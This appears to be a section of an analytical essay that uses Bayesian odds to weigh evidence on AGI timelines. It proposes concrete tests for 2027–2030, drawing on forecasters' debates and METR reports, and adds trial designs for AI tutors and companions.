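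Take two simplified views. On the short view, AGI arrives by the end of 2030. On the long view, it arrives in 2040 or later. An observation changes the odds between them by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation on the short view ÷ its chance on the long view).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone thinks the short and long views are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the short view is right, there is an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 AI completes most research projects that take a person two weeks. If the long view is right, the chance is 40%. If it happens, the odds become 80 to 40, or 2 to 1, and the chance that the short view is right rises from 50% to 67%. If it doesn't, the odds become 20 to 60, or 1 to 3, and the chance that the short view is right falls to 25%. If the chance were 80% under both views, the odds would stay at 1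 to 1, however impressive the achievement.

People who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who began at 20% would move to 33% after the success, and someone who began at 60% would move to 75%. Five successes worth 2 to 1 each would multiply to 32 to 1 if they were independent. Together they would count for less, because an AI that can do two-week research projects will probably pass several other tests too.

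An observation can be improbable under both short and long timelines and still favour one of them. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. If that forecast gave it 3% and a forecaster with a long timeline gave it 1%, the report should have tripled the odds of a short timeline relative to a long one. A result this unlikely is also a reason to check the measurement, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

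People should change their forecasts less in response to news they could have foreseen. In the invented example, the forecast has a 60% chance of rising to 67% and a 40% chance of falling to 25%, which averages out to the original 50%. Anyone who knows which way the next report will change their forecast should change it before the report comes out. Mowshowitz raised this with people who shortened their timelines in November, asking what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find.

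### What the debaters expect in 2027

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo ended their November debate with predictions for the coming year. According to Patel's introduction to the transcript, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Erdil also expects AI to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

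At the start of the debate, Kokotajlo was a little more cautious and said AI companies might not fully automate AI research until 2028 or 2029.

Erdil expects the games and the laundry even though he has the longer timeline, with a median of 2040 for full automation. A superintelligence could presumably do both too, with a capable enough robot. Suppose that beating any game on Steam by the end of 2027 has a 90% chance on the short view and 75% on the long one (both figures are invented). Success would multiply the odds on the short view by only 1.2, while failure would divide them by 2.5. A robot folding shirts in 2027 would be weak evidence that AGI is close, because Erdil, the more sceptical debater, also predicted it.

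A time limit would make the games a better test. An AI that can practise each game for thousands of hours needs only computing power to beat it. An AI that could beat an unfamiliar game in about the time a person takes would have the quick learning that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens before 2029, the main point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree, will also be only weak evidence of whose judgement to trust. If Erdil puts the chance at 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at 50%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Patel reports that both men agree their probabilities aren't hugely different.

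### Tests for 2027 to 2030

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who reports the statement, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

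An announcement that Anthropic had crossed the line would therefore add little evidence. Whether the pace keeps rising matters more. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Whether the pace keeps rising in 2027 is thus a fair test of the short timeline.

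OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition of the intern contains no success rate. A month after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This is consistent with the definition, because an intern works under direction and may be able to do a task without usually succeeding at it. But a company could also announce an automated researcher in March 2028 without providing much evidence about timelines. An outside evaluator should choose the tasks in advance, require a minimum success rate and limit the cost.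 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

The table lists tests for the next four years. Some are forecasts people have made, and the others are inferences from the arguments on each side.

| Test | If AGI is near | If AGI is distant | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress inside leading laboratories | Keeps rising well past twice the old rate | Levels off near twice the old rate, or falls back | End of 2027 |
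| How much AI speeds up software engineers | About 10 times | About 3 or 4 times | End of 2027 |
| Any video game on Steam | Beaten | Beaten (Erdil's forecast) | End of 2027 |
| Robots folding laundry at about human speed | Yes | Yes (Erdil's forecast) | End of 2027 |
| Research tasks that take a person two weeks | Agents finish most of them unaided | Agents still need correcting partway | March 2028 |
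| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Passed in 2027 | Passed in about 2030 (LEAP experts' median) | End of 2028 |
| Six months in one job | Much better in the sixth month than in the first | Needs much the same instructions throughout | End of 2028 |
| Work with no clear way to grade it | Experts rate it as highly as professionals' work | Experts still clearly prefer professionals' work | End of 2028 |
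| A day's housework in an unfamiliar home | Robots manage it unaided | Robots still need help | End of 2030 |
| Output and employment | Companies produce much more office work with fewer staff | Change is gradual and varies by occupation | End of 2030 |

The figures for software engineers come from the method that Lifland and colleagues preferred in August. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the speed-up reaches about 10 times by the end of 2027. If the amount above 1 doubled every year instead of every five months, the speed-up would be about 3.5 times by then. Lifland and colleagues like this measure because forecasters disagree less about what speed-up would amount to automated coding than about what time horizon would.

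It is hard to measure. METR has found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to surveys about it, and timed trials cover only tasks that can be timed.

Whether AI can complete eight-hour tasks by a given date is a lopsided test, because success would be weaker evidence about AGI timelines than failure. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete these tasks with 80% success, the median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. But METR put the horizon at 3.1 hours in May, and even if it grows only as fast as it has since 2019, it would reach eight hours by about March 2027. Success in 2027 would therefore show that an old trend had continued, which is compatible with AGI in 2029 or 2045. Failure by the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against a short timeline, which depends on such trends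 continuing.

The experts' answers also imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which would mean doubling about every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight requires only one and a quarter more doublings, yet they expected that to take more than three years. If growth does slow that much in 2027, the experts will have predicted a slowdown that forecasters who extrapolated the trend missed.

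Learning on the job may be the best test in the table, because both sides agree that AI lacks it now but disagree about how soon it will come. An employer could give an AI one job for six months, such as editing a weekly podcast, then have people compare its early and late work without knowing which is which. The developer would have to keep the same underlying model throughout, because otherwise an improvement might come from a new release rather than from experience. It shouldn't matter whether the AI learns by changing its weights or by keeping notes, as long as the work gets better.

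Testing AI on work without a clear grade is slow and expensive because it needs human judges. It is still worth doing, because Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One practical test would be to repeat METR's earlier exercise, in which AI designed new evaluations and staff found none of them useful. If staff in 2028 adopted half of the AI's designs without knowing who had written them, the result would be hard to dismiss as skill at passing tests.

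Housework and economic figures have later dates because they depend on more than intelligence. Companies would have to manufacture the robots, and employers would have to reorganise around the software. Seeing no effect in 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence that AGI is distant. A large effect would be strong evidence that something like AGI had already arrived, so neither sign would give much warning.

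A deliberate slowdown would make most of these tests uninformative. Mowshowitz says it would be surprising, but not shocking, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, provided that nobody slows the work. If companies pause in 2027 and the date passes without one, the short timeline will remain untested.

Forecasters should also write down their tests in advance. Kokotajlo's decision in April to lower the time horizon he required for automated coding may have been sensible, but forecasters who can change their criteria after seeing the results can make almost any result look like confirmation. Sceptics do the same when they decide, after AI passes a test, that the test never required intelligence.

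### Signs that tell little

Company leaders who need investors have a reason to predict early AGI whether or not it is coming. Todd found that their short-term predictions were only slightly early, but that record is weak evidence of whether AGI will come in 2029 or 2040. A stock-market filing deserves more weight than an interview because investors can sue over false statements. But "may imminently meet" commits Anthropic to very little, and such filings routinely list things that might never happen.

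Another saturated benchmark, a test on which AI scores nearly full marks, is also weak evidence. Developers train their models for the tests that people watch, and both sides expect them to succeed. A new benchmark is informative only if it measures something that one side thinks present methods can't learn.

User numbers mostly reflect price, convenience and habit rather than capability. A free assistant that comes with every new phone could gain hundreds of millions of users without improving, and an AI that automated research inside one company might have no public users.

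Economic growth would probably look ordinary in 2027 whether AGI is near or far, so the flat national output that sceptics often point to is weak evidence for a long timeline. They are right that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 doesn't expect it to raise output two years earlier. Even after AGI arrives, companies will need time to put it to work.

Personal experience has the same weakness. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI daily at work objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agrees that current models are poor employees but expects automated researchers to fix that, so he would also expect AI to disappoint in offices in 2026. It would be much better evidence against him if AI still disappointed there in 2029.

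### Tests for tutors and companions

Tutors and companions need their own tests, because their success depends on how they affect the people who use them. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Test | Evidence so far | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| A school year with nobody checking the tutor's messages | Two years in Tennessee, but no group did the same exercises without the tutor | Pupils with the tutor learn more than pupils with the same exercises and no tutor |
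| Standardised scores | No gain on Star Maths after ten weeks of tutoring on Eedi | A gain of at least 0.1 SD on a test the developer didn't write |
| Voluntary use after the first months | The median Tennessee student messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days, in compulsory sessions | Half of pupils still use the tutor every week in month nine, though nobody requires it |
| Wellbeing after a year with a companion | Randomised trials lasting about a month | Users are less lonely than people without a companion, and see friends as often |

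A trial now under way should help with the second of these. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a randomised trial of Eedi's tutoring in UK state secondary schools during the 2026–27 school year, with about 236 classes and 5,900 pupils. Some classes use the platform in their lessons and the others carry on as usual. The main outcome is again pupils' scores on the Star Maths test, and the researchers will look particularly at pupils from low-income families. They will also record how much pupils use the platform and what teachers think of it.

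Even a trial that large could miss a worthwhile gain. J-PAL reports that the researchers sized it to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. If they aimed for the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 0.084 SD, the better year's result in Tennessee. A null result in 2027 would therefore rule out a large effect but not a modest one. A positive result would show that the whole package works in lessons, but not how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the exercises and the teachers.

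Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of a companion. Researchers could recruit lonely adults, give a randomly chosen half a free companion for a year and offer it to the others afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, they would need about 3,140 people, split evenly between the two groups, to complete the final survey. In the earlier survey of Character.AI users, nearly two thirds had dropped out after about a year. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit more than 9,000 people. They should also check on participants a few months after access ends, because a companion that people miss badly once it is gone could look beneficial while they have it.

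Success in these trials would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Good tutoring in school mathematics already seems possible without AGI, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in timetables, teachers and children's willingness to work. Suppose a tutor has a 50% chance of raising standardised scores by 0.1 SD in some trial by 2030 if AGI is near, and a 45% chance if it is distant. A success would then multiply the odds that AGI is near by only 10/9. Failure would be equally weak evidence, because pupils may ignore a tutor however good it is.

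The early arrival of AGI would at first provide little evidence about whether tutors work. If a laboratory released AGI in October 2028, the English school year would already have started, so the first full-year trial would begin in September 2029 and its results would come after the summer of 2030. Faster research can't shorten a school year, so nearly all the evidence on tutors before 2030 will come from systems that predate AGI, even if the short timeline is right.

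One partial exception would be a tutor that taught a child noticeably better in June than it had the previous September because it had learned how that child thinks, without a new model or a better lesson plan. It would also have passed the test of learning on the job, which would be evidence for a shorter timeline whether or not the child's scores rose enough to impress a school.
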